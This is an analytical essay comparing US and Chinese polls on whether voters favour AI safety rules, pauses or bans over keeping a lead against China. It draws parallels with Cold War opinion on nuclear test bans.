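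In a third poll, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 what AI regulation should prioritise, and 80% chose protecting the public interest while 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). People in all seven countries of a conjoint experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also preferred safety to innovation.

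### When the question mentions China

President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Several polls have put a version of that argument to voters.

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be, and offered two answers. 80% chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" (Fox News, 2025).

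The result was 80% to 19% both when Fox named China and when it asked only about innovation five months later. The same two firms, one Democratic and one Republican, directed both polls and drew their samples from a national voter file. The margin of error for the difference between two such polls is about 3.5 points, so this looks like evidence that mentioning China reduces support for caution little, if at all. But the cautious answer was also worded differently, and opinion may have changed between the polls. In December, interviewers had also just asked respondents whom they trusted to regulate AI, which may have made them think about regulation.

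The December question also doesn't specify that the US would lose its lead by developing AI carefully. A respondent could believe the US would stay ahead anyway and prefer that the government focus on safety.

Two polls by Change Research stated the loss more directly, and a majority chose stricter rules in both, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The March 2025 poll asked 2,299 registered voters about stricter domestic rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. The April 2026 poll asked another 2,702 about stricter rules that could mean ceding the lead in AI to China.

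These polls could have been the most useful, because the same firm asked about the milder cost and then the harsher one. But Swartz's article gives no percentages, and its description would still be correct if support had fallen from 70% to 52%. The article does describe Republicans slightly differently in the two years. In 2025 a majority of them supported stricter rules, while in 2026 more of them wanted regulation than opposed it, which could mean less than half. Support may have fallen, but this difference in wording isn't enough to establish that.

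In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US, so a voter who feared China had a reason to choose either answer.

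In the second question, which named China, half of voters wanted the US to use its lead to impose safety restrictions and demanding tests, so that no country could build powerful AI. Another 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The question's premise was that the US was ahead and could hold every other country back, so respondents who chose restrictions were not accepting a slowdown that would let China overtake the US.

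### A much closer result

The question closest to the politicians' argument drew the weakest support for regulation. In March 2026, the polling firm RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk (Napolitan News Service, 2026). In response, 43% said "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation", 33% said strict regulations that might let countries like China become the world leader in AI, and 24% chose neither.

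The 10-point lead for regulation is probably real, given the margin of error of about 5 points, but it is far smaller than the 61-point lead in both Fox polls.

| Poll | Who paid | Cost or rival named | Chose caution | Chose speed or the lead | Caution's share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Slower development | 80% | 9% | 90% |
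| Fox News, May 2026 | Fox News | Lower priority for innovation | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Fox News | Lower priority for a lead over China | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | AI Policy Institute | Giving up a race to outpace China | 50% | 23% | 68% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | No client named | Possibly ceding the lead to China | A majority | Not given | Over 50% |
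| RMG Research, March 2026 | Napolitan News Service | China might become the world leader | 43% | 33% | 57% |

The last column leaves out people who gave no preference. Some polls had far more of them than others, partly because people find it easier to say "not sure" online than to a telephone interviewer.

Support seems to fall from the top of the table to the bottom, as the downside of slowing AI becomes plainer. I put only moderate weight on this pattern because the questions differ in other ways too. RMG's question names a specific danger of strict regulation but none of light regulation. Had the first answer been "letting companies develop AI programs that might help terrorists make weapons", more people would surely have chosen it. The Fox question from December has the opposite imbalance, because it mentions risks only in the cautious answer and names no danger of caution.

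RMG also asked about risk rather than policy. Someone might consider a Chinese lead the bigger danger and still want safety tests if they doubt that testing would cause China to pull ahead. Others may think light regulation is riskier without wanting strict rules. The word "strict" probably puts off some people who would accept rules if the question left it out.

The polls suggest that a large majority prefers caution when the question offers a lead over China as an alternative priority. A smaller group, perhaps only a plurality, prefers it when the question presents a Chinese lead as the result of regulation. No poll in the table found more people against caution than for it. But the RMG result suggests that the 80% figures don't show how voters would respond to a campaign that blamed safety rules for a Chinese victory.

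### How much do people want the lead?

RAND concluded from its 2025 survey that the public appears to agree that winning the AI race "should be a top national priority". But respondents rated the importance of US leadership without ranking it against other goals. When Fox asked people to choose a top priority later that year, only 19% chose rapid advancement to keep the lead.

Both results can be right. RAND's result shows that most people care about the lead, and Fox's shows that most people rank it second. Change Research's March 2025 poll also found both views: a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development, and a majority preferred stricter rules at home.

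Voters who want safety rules but also want the US to stay ahead can support slowing China by restricting what it can buy. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Polls that force a choice between safety and speed leave this option out, although a government could pursue it. Some people who choose safety in these polls may be assuming that the US will hold China back by other means. If so, their support depends on those means working.

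Many voters may also have chosen safety because they gave up nothing by doing so. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, commissioned the poll for his new organisation, which probably would not have wanted AI to rank so low. People can have firm opinions on subjects they rarely think about, but they have usually heard fewer of the counterarguments.

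### Regulation, a pause and a ban

Most of the cautious answers so far are in favor of rules or "careful development", which could slow AI a little or not at all. People are less supportive of slowing AI as a goal in itself.

Short and Casper (2025), in *Public Perspectives on AI Governance*, asked 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 policy proposals in March 2025. Majorities supported 17 of them. The exception was slowing the overall pace of AI development, which 38% supported. Measures to label AI-generated content had the most support, averaging 91%.

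The sample is small and comes from only three states, so the exact figure matters little. But the 53-point gap between the most and least popular proposals is much too large to be due to chance, and it appeared without any mention of China. That suggests a deliberate slowdown is less popular than safety rules even when rivalry isn't raised. People may worry about losing useful products, or doubt that the government could slow AI at all. Some of the other 62% may have been neutral rather than opposed.

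The low figure is hard to reconcile with AP-NORC's finding, reported by Labow, that 64% think AI is developing too fast. Part of the explanation may be that some people who think AI is moving too fast want protection for workers or tests before release, rather than a slowdown of all AI research.

Pollsters began asking about a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. TIME mentions an early AI Policy Institute poll in which 82% preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. Such results are mainly of historical interest, because AI has changed a great deal since then and the poll question began by mentioning the possibility that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

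*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a newer survey from the AI Policy Institute, shows how much support for a halt depends on the alternative. In it, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI systems. One policy was mandatory standards requiring companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as people using AI to make biological weapons or AI escaping human control. Another was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The third was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.

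| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban is 63% when the alternative is no regulation and 21% when the alternative is standards, so an advocate could truthfully cite either figure. The institute concludes that the 63% were rejecting the unregulated option more than they were asking for a ban, and its data support that. The proposed ban is also closer to a pause with no fixed end, because it would be lifted once research showed that the new systems were safe.

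In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. As worded, this is also a conditional halt to frontier development. It may be more popular than the ban because it would take effect later, and people who think AI is still far from human intelligence may not expect it to stop anything soon. Respondents also had to agree or disagree with a single statement, a format that tends to inflate support.

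Most Republican voters support letting the government delay a dangerous AI system, even though their party's president opposes a slowdown. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 81% of 750 Republican voters said the government should be able to delay an AI system's release if national security experts found that it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. The question covered only systems already found to be dangerous, whereas a general pause would hold back systems before anyone knows how dangerous they are.

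The AI Policy Institute says it paired most of its policies with the strongest objection to each. But none of the three options, as the institute describes them, mentions China, even though its introduction lists losing strategic ground to China among the main arguments against regulation. The 78% and the 66% are therefore evidence about views on regulation in general, not on regulation that might let China win. Standards of this kind also need not slow anyone down much, and a voter could choose them believing that American companies would meet them and stay ahead.

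There is even less evidence on whether people would support a halt that might give China the lead, because none of these polls had respondents weigh a unilateral American pause against that outcome. Fewer people support a slowdown than support standards, so a much smaller loss of support would leave a slowdown without a majority.

### Who paid for the questions

Groups with a stake in the answer paid for many of these polls. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for more caution, and ARI also favours safeguards. A sponsor can usually influence the results by choosing which question to ask, without falsifying anything.

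In a poll for TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, 69% of voters considered a single national standard for AI development important so that start-ups could compete with bigger companies (TechNet, 2025). In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. The industry wants a national standard largely because it would replace state laws, so both supporters and opponents of replacing those laws can claim that the public agrees with them.

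The two results are compatible, because the half of the institute's respondents who wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passed federal rules could also favour a national standard. But TechNet's question included a sympathetic reason, helping small companies, while the institute's mentioned the states losing their powers.

A sponsor can also compare answers to questions that aren't comparable. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers, paid for a survey on AI. It found that AI guardrails were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology, according to *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). If respondents rated the two ideas separately, the survey shows which has more support but doesn't show which people would give up if they had to choose.

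Sponsorship doesn't explain the high support for caution, however. The AI Policy Institute's 75% is slightly lower than the 80% that Fox News found with a similar question, and Fox wasn't campaigning for AI regulation. Gallup and the University of Maryland also found around 80% support for safety rules. The sponsor matters more for narrower claims, such as support for one particular bill, where a few words in the question can decide which side has the majority.

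### Why might a rival matter more for weapons?

In Gallup's 2025 survey, support for developing autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had already developed them, yet 80% of the same sample would keep safety rules even if that meant slower development. At least 33% of respondents must have held both views (53 + 80 − 100).

One explanation is that people think about civilian harms from AI differently from military threats. A faulty medical program or a convincing deepfake hurts Americans at home whichever country has the best AI, so a Chinese lead is no reason to want a worse medical program. But people feel exposed when only the enemy has a weapon, and the obvious remedy is to get one too.

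The explanation is plausible, but Gallup's survey can't show that a rival matters less for safety rules than for weapons, because it mentioned other nations in the weapons question and not in the safety question. Among people who took a side, mentioning other nations raised support for the weapons by 17 points, from 45% to 62%. The gap between Gallup's safety question and RMG's question about China is 33 points, from 90% to 57%. If the mention of China caused that whole gap, a rival would move opinion on safety rules more than on weapons. It almost certainly didn't cause all of it, and the two Fox polls suggest an effect close to zero, but the available polls are compatible with either a large or a small effect.

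The contrast may also arise partly because support for the weapons started much lower than support for safety rules. If people's leanings on each question follow a bell curve, and mentioning a rival pushes everyone the same distance away from restraint, then moving support for the weapons from 39% to 53% takes a push of about a third of a standard deviation. The same push would lower support for safety rules from 80% to about 69%, so a large majority would still favor the rules even though the rival had affected both opinions equally. Reducing support for the rules to 50% would take a push more than twice as large.

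Existing surveys support the idea that people expect the harm from AI to be domestic. In the Annenberg surveys, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. For US competition with China, 43% expected a negative effect and 5% a positive one, but 30% were not sure, more than for any of the other 12 subjects. Some of the 43% may have expected the US to fall behind, and others that the competition would become more dangerous.

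In Fox's May 2026 poll, 51% of voters wanted the US to co-ordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49% wanted it to act independently. Since 80% put protecting the public ahead of innovation, at least 29% must have wanted that protection and preferred the US to act alone (80 + 49 − 100). These voters don't seem to think safety at home should depend on what other countries agree to, though some may simply distrust international bodies.

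None of this shows that domestic harm is *why* people resist the argument about China. The explanation also fits some rules better than others. If the US requires tests for every AI program sold to American hospitals, the tests protect patients from Chinese programs as well as American ones. But if the US slows only its own frontier research, Americans may still be harmed by what a less careful rival builds. People who are worried about domestic harm should therefore support product tests more than a unilateral slowdown. Short and Casper's results fit that prediction, but a simple dislike of slowing down could also explain them.

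In survey experiments on autonomous weapons, news of a rival's programme raised support, but so did news of an ally's. The experiments therefore have not shown that exposure explains the effect of news about a rival.

Governments may not separate weapons from civilian rules as neatly as voters do. Abiri argues that a race mindset makes each major power wary of binding limits because they might restrain it more than its rival. The distinction is also becoming harder to draw. In April 2026, the AI Policy Institute notes, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, to a vetted group of partners working on defence. People can see a safety rule that delays such a model either as protection from a dangerous product or as a decision to go without a weapon.

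An experiment could use that ambiguity. Researchers would ask everyone about the same model and the same rule, a six-month delay for safety tests. They would describe the model to half of the respondents as an office assistant that might leak private data, and to the other half as a tool that could disable an enemy's power grid. Within each half, a random group would also read that China was about to release an equivalent. If exposure explains the difference, news of the Chinese model should reduce support for the delay much more among people who read about the power grid. No published study appears to have tried this.

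## Who is moved by the argument that a rival is racing?

How much Americans care about the AI race varies widely between groups, which national totals don't show. The table shows how several groups answered when the Pew Research Center asked in June 2026 how important it was for the US to lead the world in developing AI. The party groups include people who only lean towards a party.

| Group | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
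|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats | 34% | 29% |
| Men | 50% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 25% |
| Aged 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| Aged 30–49 | 37% | 25% |
| Aged 50–64 | 51% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 50% | 18% |
| No bachelor's degree | 39% | 24% |

The gap between the oldest and youngest adults is 30 points, wider than the 20-point gap between the parties. Men vote Republican more often than women do, so party may explain part of the gap between the sexes. It can't explain the education gap, because graduates lean Democratic yet care more about the lead. Older people vote more than younger people, so a politician who campaigns on the race with China probably has a more receptive audience than a poll of all adults suggests.

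Republicans and Democrats often agree about AI regulation when a poll doesn't mention a rival. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 survey in which 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI. The researchers had expected a party divide and found none. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development.

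In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The question asked people to judge the government's record while a Republican was president, so a Republican who wants strict rules may still hesitate to fault it. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to trust the US to regulate AI effectively in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey.

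Partisan differences also appear when the question puts the American lead at stake. Swartz reports that Republicans were clearly more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents in the April 2026 poll that weighed stricter rules against ceding the lead to China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to the Politico Poll in September 2026 were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk from AI, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to put the lead first.

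### Starting point or movement?

The polls don't establish that the argument about China moves Republicans further than Democrats, because a trade-off question shows only where each group ends up. Suppose 45% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats choose stricter rules over keeping the lead. That result is consistent with support of 60% and 75% when China isn't mentioned, which would mean the argument lowered support by 15 points in each party. It is also consistent with 70% in both parties, which would mean the argument lowered support by 25 points among Republicans and 10 among Democrats.

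The agreement in some plain polls supports the second possibility, but the Annenberg result supports the first. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 75% of each party preferred a careful approach over racing other countries, which also counts against a special Republican reaction.

America's New Majority Project comes closest to measuring whether the argument changes opinions. It found that the prospect of China becoming the world leader in AI could soften support for restrictions, although rapid development remained a minority position. This finding is about the public as a whole and doesn't show whether the parties respond differently.

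Measuring such a difference takes a large experiment. If 1,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats take part, and half of each party reads about Chinese progress, the margin of error for the effect within one party is about 6 points. For the difference between the two parties' effects, it is nearly 9 points, because chance affects all four groups. If the news moved Republicans by 12 points and Democrats by 6, the researchers probably couldn't tell whether the parties had reacted differently.

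Hawkishness raises the same problem. Jungherr and colleagues found that people with hawkish views were more supportive of military AI, but this describes their starting point, not how they react to news of a rival. Hawks might react most strongly because they care most about relative power. But many of them presumably already assume that the rival is racing and want to match it, so the news would change their views little. In that case, it would mostly move moderates. A campaign built on fear of China would then make moderates sound more like hawks, and the gap between the two groups in polls would narrow just when the argument was having its greatest effect.

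### Can leaders change opinion on arms control?

Party differences may also come from the parties' leaders. An elite cue is a signal from a leader, party or expert about which position to take. Such cues should matter most on subjects people know little about, such as arms control.

*New Report* (2024), from ELISS, an experimental research laboratory for international security, describes a survey of 5,002 people in the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in September and October 2023. Respondents in every country reported rather limited knowledge of nuclear arms control, but over 85% supported a new treaty with Russia and almost 90% supported one with China. Most did not see Russia's conduct towards Ukraine as an obstacle to negotiating. When asked for the most compelling reason against a treaty, more than a third in each country chose the risk that the other side would cheat.

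Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf explain such results in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2025). They argue that people who find a treaty's details too technical judge it by simple ideas. One might be that treaties make war less likely, and another that the enemy always cheats. Politicians and experts can shift opinion by appealing to either idea.

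Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control* summarizes a study that combined a survey in five countries with a follow-up experiment on elite cues in the US and Britain. The researchers describe public opinion on arms control as elastic and susceptible to these cues. The centre's summary gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether a determined campaign could reduce 85% support to a minority or only lower it slightly. The survey alone couldn't answer that either, because high support from people with little knowledge may be fragile or may express a steady wish to avoid nuclear war.

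Several US surveys suggest that Republicans don't simply adopt a Republican president's position. In October 2018, Trump announced that the US would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement with Moscow that banned a class of missiles. In a 2019 survey by CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, two thirds of respondents opposed withdrawing, including a majority of Republicans. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84–88% of Americans supported arms control talks with Russia and China, with agreement across the parties. When New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, 89% of Trump voters supported capping those arsenals, according to NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?*.

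These results don't contradict the experiment. An experiment ensures that people receive the cue, but many of these respondents may never have heard what the president thought, because a president has to compete for their attention.

### Why a hawk's signature counts for more

The effect of a cue may depend on who gives it. According to an old saying in American politics, only Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could have gone to China and made peace with its communist government. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) examines this idea with a mathematical model of how the US Senate approves arms control treaties.

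In the model, politicians value both spending at home and their country's share of some international prize, such as influence. Military strength relative to the rival determines that share. If their country devotes a fraction *m* of its resources to the military and the rival devotes *r*, a politician's payoff is (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*). Here *g* is the weight the politician puts on the prize, so it is higher for hawks than for doves.

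The following numbers are invented to show how the model works. The US spends 5% of its resources on the military and the rival spends 4%. A treaty would cut each by one percentage point, but the rival might cheat and stay at 4%. The hawk's *g* is 0.25 and the dove's is 0.16.

| Payoff to | No treaty | Treaty, and the rival complies | Treaty, and the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish president | 1.089 | 1.103 | 1.085 |
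| Dovish president | 1.039 | 1.051 | 1.040 |

Most senators know less than the president about whether a rival will comply with a treaty. When a hawkish president signs one, they can infer that the president expects the rival to comply, because a hawk gains from the treaty only if it does. They can infer much less when a dove signs, because a dove wanted to spend less on the military anyway and so gains even if the rival cheats.

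Doves can still get treaties approved, but they have to concede more. In the model, a dovish president can win the endorsement of a senator who specialises in defence by offering more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can trust this endorsement even if they know it was given in exchange for spending, as long as the endorser is hawkish enough. Kreps and colleagues compare treaties under Republican and Democratic presidents and find this pattern. George W. Bush had no trouble getting an arms reduction treaty approved, while Barack Obama won approval of New START only by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal.

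Kreps and colleagues deliberately leave voters out of their model, which explains why hawks find it easier to win over senators. They cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, in which a majority supported the treaty but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Voters who pay attention could reason as the senators do, since they know even less about the rival. If so, a president with a reputation for being tough on China could win more public support for limits on AI than one who had always wanted them. A hawk who argues against limits should be less persuasive, because people expect hawks to oppose limits whether or not the limits are dangerous.

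### Trump's case against slowing down

Trump made that argument in September 2026. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) reports that on 14 September, after a weekend in which AI company leaders had pleaded for regulation, he called their warnings a "HOAX". He also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that China would benefit most from a slowdown, according to Fortune's *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026).

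In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted over two days, 73% of Republicans said safety was their top priority on AI and 18% said innovation. Democrats differed only slightly, at 80% and 10%.

Republicans were also much less sure of Trump on AI than in general. In the same poll, 77% approved of his overall performance but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, so at least 37% approved of Trump overall without approving of this policy. On AI policy, 42% answered "not sure" and 18% disapproved. Many may have had no clear idea what the policy was, in which case they couldn't have taken a cue from it. When asked which goal Trump put first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure.

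It is harder to say whether Trump's statements changed Republican opinion, because no available poll put the same question to Republicans shortly before and after them. The nearest baseline is Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, in which only 13% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI and about three quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies. The September result doesn't suggest that support for regulation fell, but the questions differ too much to rule out a modest drop. If about a third of the September sample was Republican, the margin of error for that group was about 5 points. The September question also didn't mention China, so it may not have identified Republicans who want safety in general but would give it up to stay ahead of China.

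Later national polls show no obvious turn towards Trump's position. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new AI regulations. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. Support could still have fallen among Republicans if it rose among Democrats, and these totals wouldn't show it.

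September was a poor test of Trump's influence for other reasons too. Republicans were hearing conflicting messages from their own side. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development so the government could catch up, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had joined the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in opposing AI, as Roytburg (2026) notes in Fortune. Kreps and colleagues' reasoning also suggests that AI executives who ask for regulation of their own products may be unusually persuasive, so their warnings could have offset Trump's message. Many Republicans had probably already heard that message, since Trump had long described AI as a race for global dominance.

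Trump was also losing support for reasons unrelated to AI. Morris (2026), in *Poll*, reports that the president's approval among Republicans had fallen by 11 points in a month and that only 21% of Americans approved of his record on prices. This loss of support may have made him less persuasive on any subject, including AI. It could also make him appear more persuasive in polls of Republicans. If disappointed supporters stop calling themselves Republicans, those who remain will agree with Trump more, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

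Trump may have more power to build support for restraint than to reduce it. Wang (2026) reports in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that Trump and the Chinese government agreed in May 2026 to co-operate on AI "guardrails". If voters reason like the senators in the model, people who distrust China would be more reassured by Trump's endorsement of a detailed agreement than by a Democrat's. A pollster could test this by describing the same agreement to all respondents and randomly varying which president is said to have negotiated it.

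### What people will pay to compete

Evidence from other countries suggests that rivalry makes people more willing to accept economic costs. In *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Singer (2024) studied opinion in Britain, Taiwan and Israel using surveys and natural experiments, which compare people affected by a real event with people who were not.

The finding about costs comes from the part on Taiwan, whose importance in making advanced computer chips is sometimes called its "Silicon Shield". Taiwan controls a product that other countries can't easily replace, which gives it a chokepoint, a place in the supply chain where it can put pressure on them. Singer examined how people weigh the costs of keeping such chokepoints and concluded that the public is more willing to bear economic costs when technological competition is with an adversary.

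This willingness to pay to stay ahead of an adversary could help or harm AI safety. People might accept the cost of safety tests if leaders presented the tests as protection against foreign sabotage or theft. But slowing AI research could also mean losing the lead, and the people who will pay to keep it may be the least willing to give it up for safety. The thesis is evidence that they would accept higher prices or lost trade, not that they would accept a greater risk of an AI disaster.

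Singer's British research found that people prefer to buy technology from friendly countries. In Israel, people responded hawkishly to threats even after the Iron Dome missile defence system had greatly reduced the physical danger. If Americans react similarly, they might be just as receptive to warnings about the race even with a comfortable lead over China. But Taiwan and Israel face far more immediate threats than the US does, so reactions there may be stronger.

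### Public opinion in China

People who argue for racing assume that China won't hold back, so it matters whether the Chinese public wants it to. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious. About 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed. Fewer students favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems (35%) than opposed it (43%). Most (61%) disagreed that AI would be developed safely without co-operation between China and the US.

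Americans polled in 2023 were keener on a pause than the students. Corvino and Li cite YouGov results of 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against, and a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities that found 51% in favour and 25% against. Fear of falling behind the US probably doesn't explain the students' reluctance, because the proposed pause would have applied everywhere. Optimism is a better explanation, since 80% of the students thought AI would do more good than harm and only 17% worried that it could eventually threaten the human race.

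Surveys beyond these two universities show a similar preference for rules over a halt. The Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, asked a Chinese sample about pausing "giant AI experiments". About 27% supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and about 6% supported a pause in all research on large models. But 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* covered seven countries and found the highest support for regulation in China, Britain and the US.

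China began regulating AI in 2021, so Chinese respondents who favour regulation are endorsing existing policy, while Americans who favour it may be asking for a change. None of these surveys asked Chinese respondents whether they would accept limits if the US kept racing, so they can't show whether rivalry weakens Chinese support for restraint.

Censorship makes Chinese survey answers harder to interpret. Wang cites a KPMG survey in which 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, but argues that nobody should take the Chinese figure at face value. The state removes articles that conflict with its aims for AI. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, warned about surveillance and a planned national online ID system, the authorities deleted the posts and suspended Lao's account. Some respondents may have few doubts about AI because they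 rarely encounter criticism of it, and others may hide their doubts.

Corvino and Li's respondents were anonymous, but they had to submit their IDs for the messaging app WeChat to be paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge that the majorities for regulation and for co-operation with the US both match the government's preferences. Caution about contradicting the government is less likely to explain support for a pause, because a pause was not government policy. If caution affected those answers at all, it probably made support look lower than it was.

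Even an accurate poll would be little help in predicting what Beijing will do. Wang points out that China has no independent campaign groups, unions or investigative journalists who could turn private worries about AI into political pressure. The government restricts products it considers harmful, but on its own terms. The students' views may matter more in the long run, since many graduates of these universities go on to influential positions. For now, Americans can learn more about whether China would keep to a limit on AI from its government's conduct, and from any inspections it allows, than from Chinese public opinion.

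## What happened to support for nuclear restraint when the Soviet Union seemed to be gaining?

Americans have had only a few years to react to a rival in AI, but pollsters asked them about nuclear weapons, tests and treaties during four decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) collected more than 500 surveys conducted between 1938 and 1988. Several date from times when the Soviet Union seemed to be catching up or pulling ahead.

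On 23 September 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, which ended the American monopoly. The next month, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) asked Americans whether they would favour international control of atomic energy. If it meant UN inspectors checking every country, 77% were in favour and 13% against. A majority still supported it if every country, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had to destroy its bombs, with 57% in favour and 32% against.

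### Stopping alone and stopping together

NORC's questions on nuclear testing distinguished unilateral from reciprocal restraint more clearly than most recent polls on AI do. In March 1955, NORC asked whether the US "should continue its hydrogen bomb tests, or should we stop them now", and 80% wanted to continue while 15% wanted to stop. It then asked those who wanted to continue whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to end the tests, and 62% of them said yes.

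That 62% is half of the whole sample (0.62 × 80%). As Graham points out, the 15% who would have stopped anyway would presumably have accepted an agreement too. So about 65% would have accepted a mutual ban, while 27% wanted to keep testing regardless and 8% had no opinion. A pollster who asked only the first question would have reported that Americans rejected restraint by five to one.

Most supporters of a mutual ban still disliked the Soviet Union. In December 1956, 88% of Americans rated it unfavourably and 5% favourably. If both polls were accurate and opinion was steady between them, at least 53% of Americans both disliked the Soviet Union and would have accepted a mutual ban (65 + 88 − 100). In an April 1957 poll of Minnesotans, 87% thought they could not count on Russia to stop its tests if the US stopped.

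In 1956, Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed an end to tests of large hydrogen bombs, but he either presented it as a step for the United States alone or failed to stress that it would require Soviet agreement. President Eisenhower, who had access to confidential State Department polls, attacked the proposal as one-sided and insisted on strict verification. Most political reporters concluded that the issue had hurt Stevenson, and Graham agrees. Stevenson could have campaigned instead for a mutual ban, which most of the public supported.

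Fear of radioactive fallout built less support for restraint than histories of the period suggest, and it did not persuade most Americans that their country should stop testing first. By 1957, 52% of Americans thought fallout was a real danger. But in polls from 1958 to 1963, only about 10–20% of the public gave it as a reason to stop testing or support a ban.

### The moratorium and the test ban

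The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the US free to resume testing, but he did not resume it. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium at the end of August 1961 and exploded about 50 devices in the atmosphere within 60 days. The US resumed underground tests in September and atmospheric tests the following spring.

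The table shows readings from Graham's collection. Several come from state polls, which may not match the country as a whole.

| Date | Who answered | Question | For restraint | Against restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1960 | Minnesotans | Is it a good idea to start testing again this year? | 51% | 28% |
| September 1961 | Minnesotans | Do you approve of the US resuming tests after Russia did? | At most 11% | 89% |
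| November 1961 | Iowans | Should the US resume tests in the atmosphere? | 32% | 55% |
| April 1962 | Iowans | The same question | 23% | 61% |
| August 1963 | Americans who had heard of the test ban treaty | Should the Senate approve it? | 63% | 17% |
| October 1963 | Iowans | Do you favour the US signing the treaty? | 69% | 13% |

Much of the change in opinion came before the Soviet breach, though the first two rows make the breach look like the cause. Graham reports that majorities already favoured renewed American testing in the first half of 1961, before the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. Frustration with the stalled talks may have been one reason.

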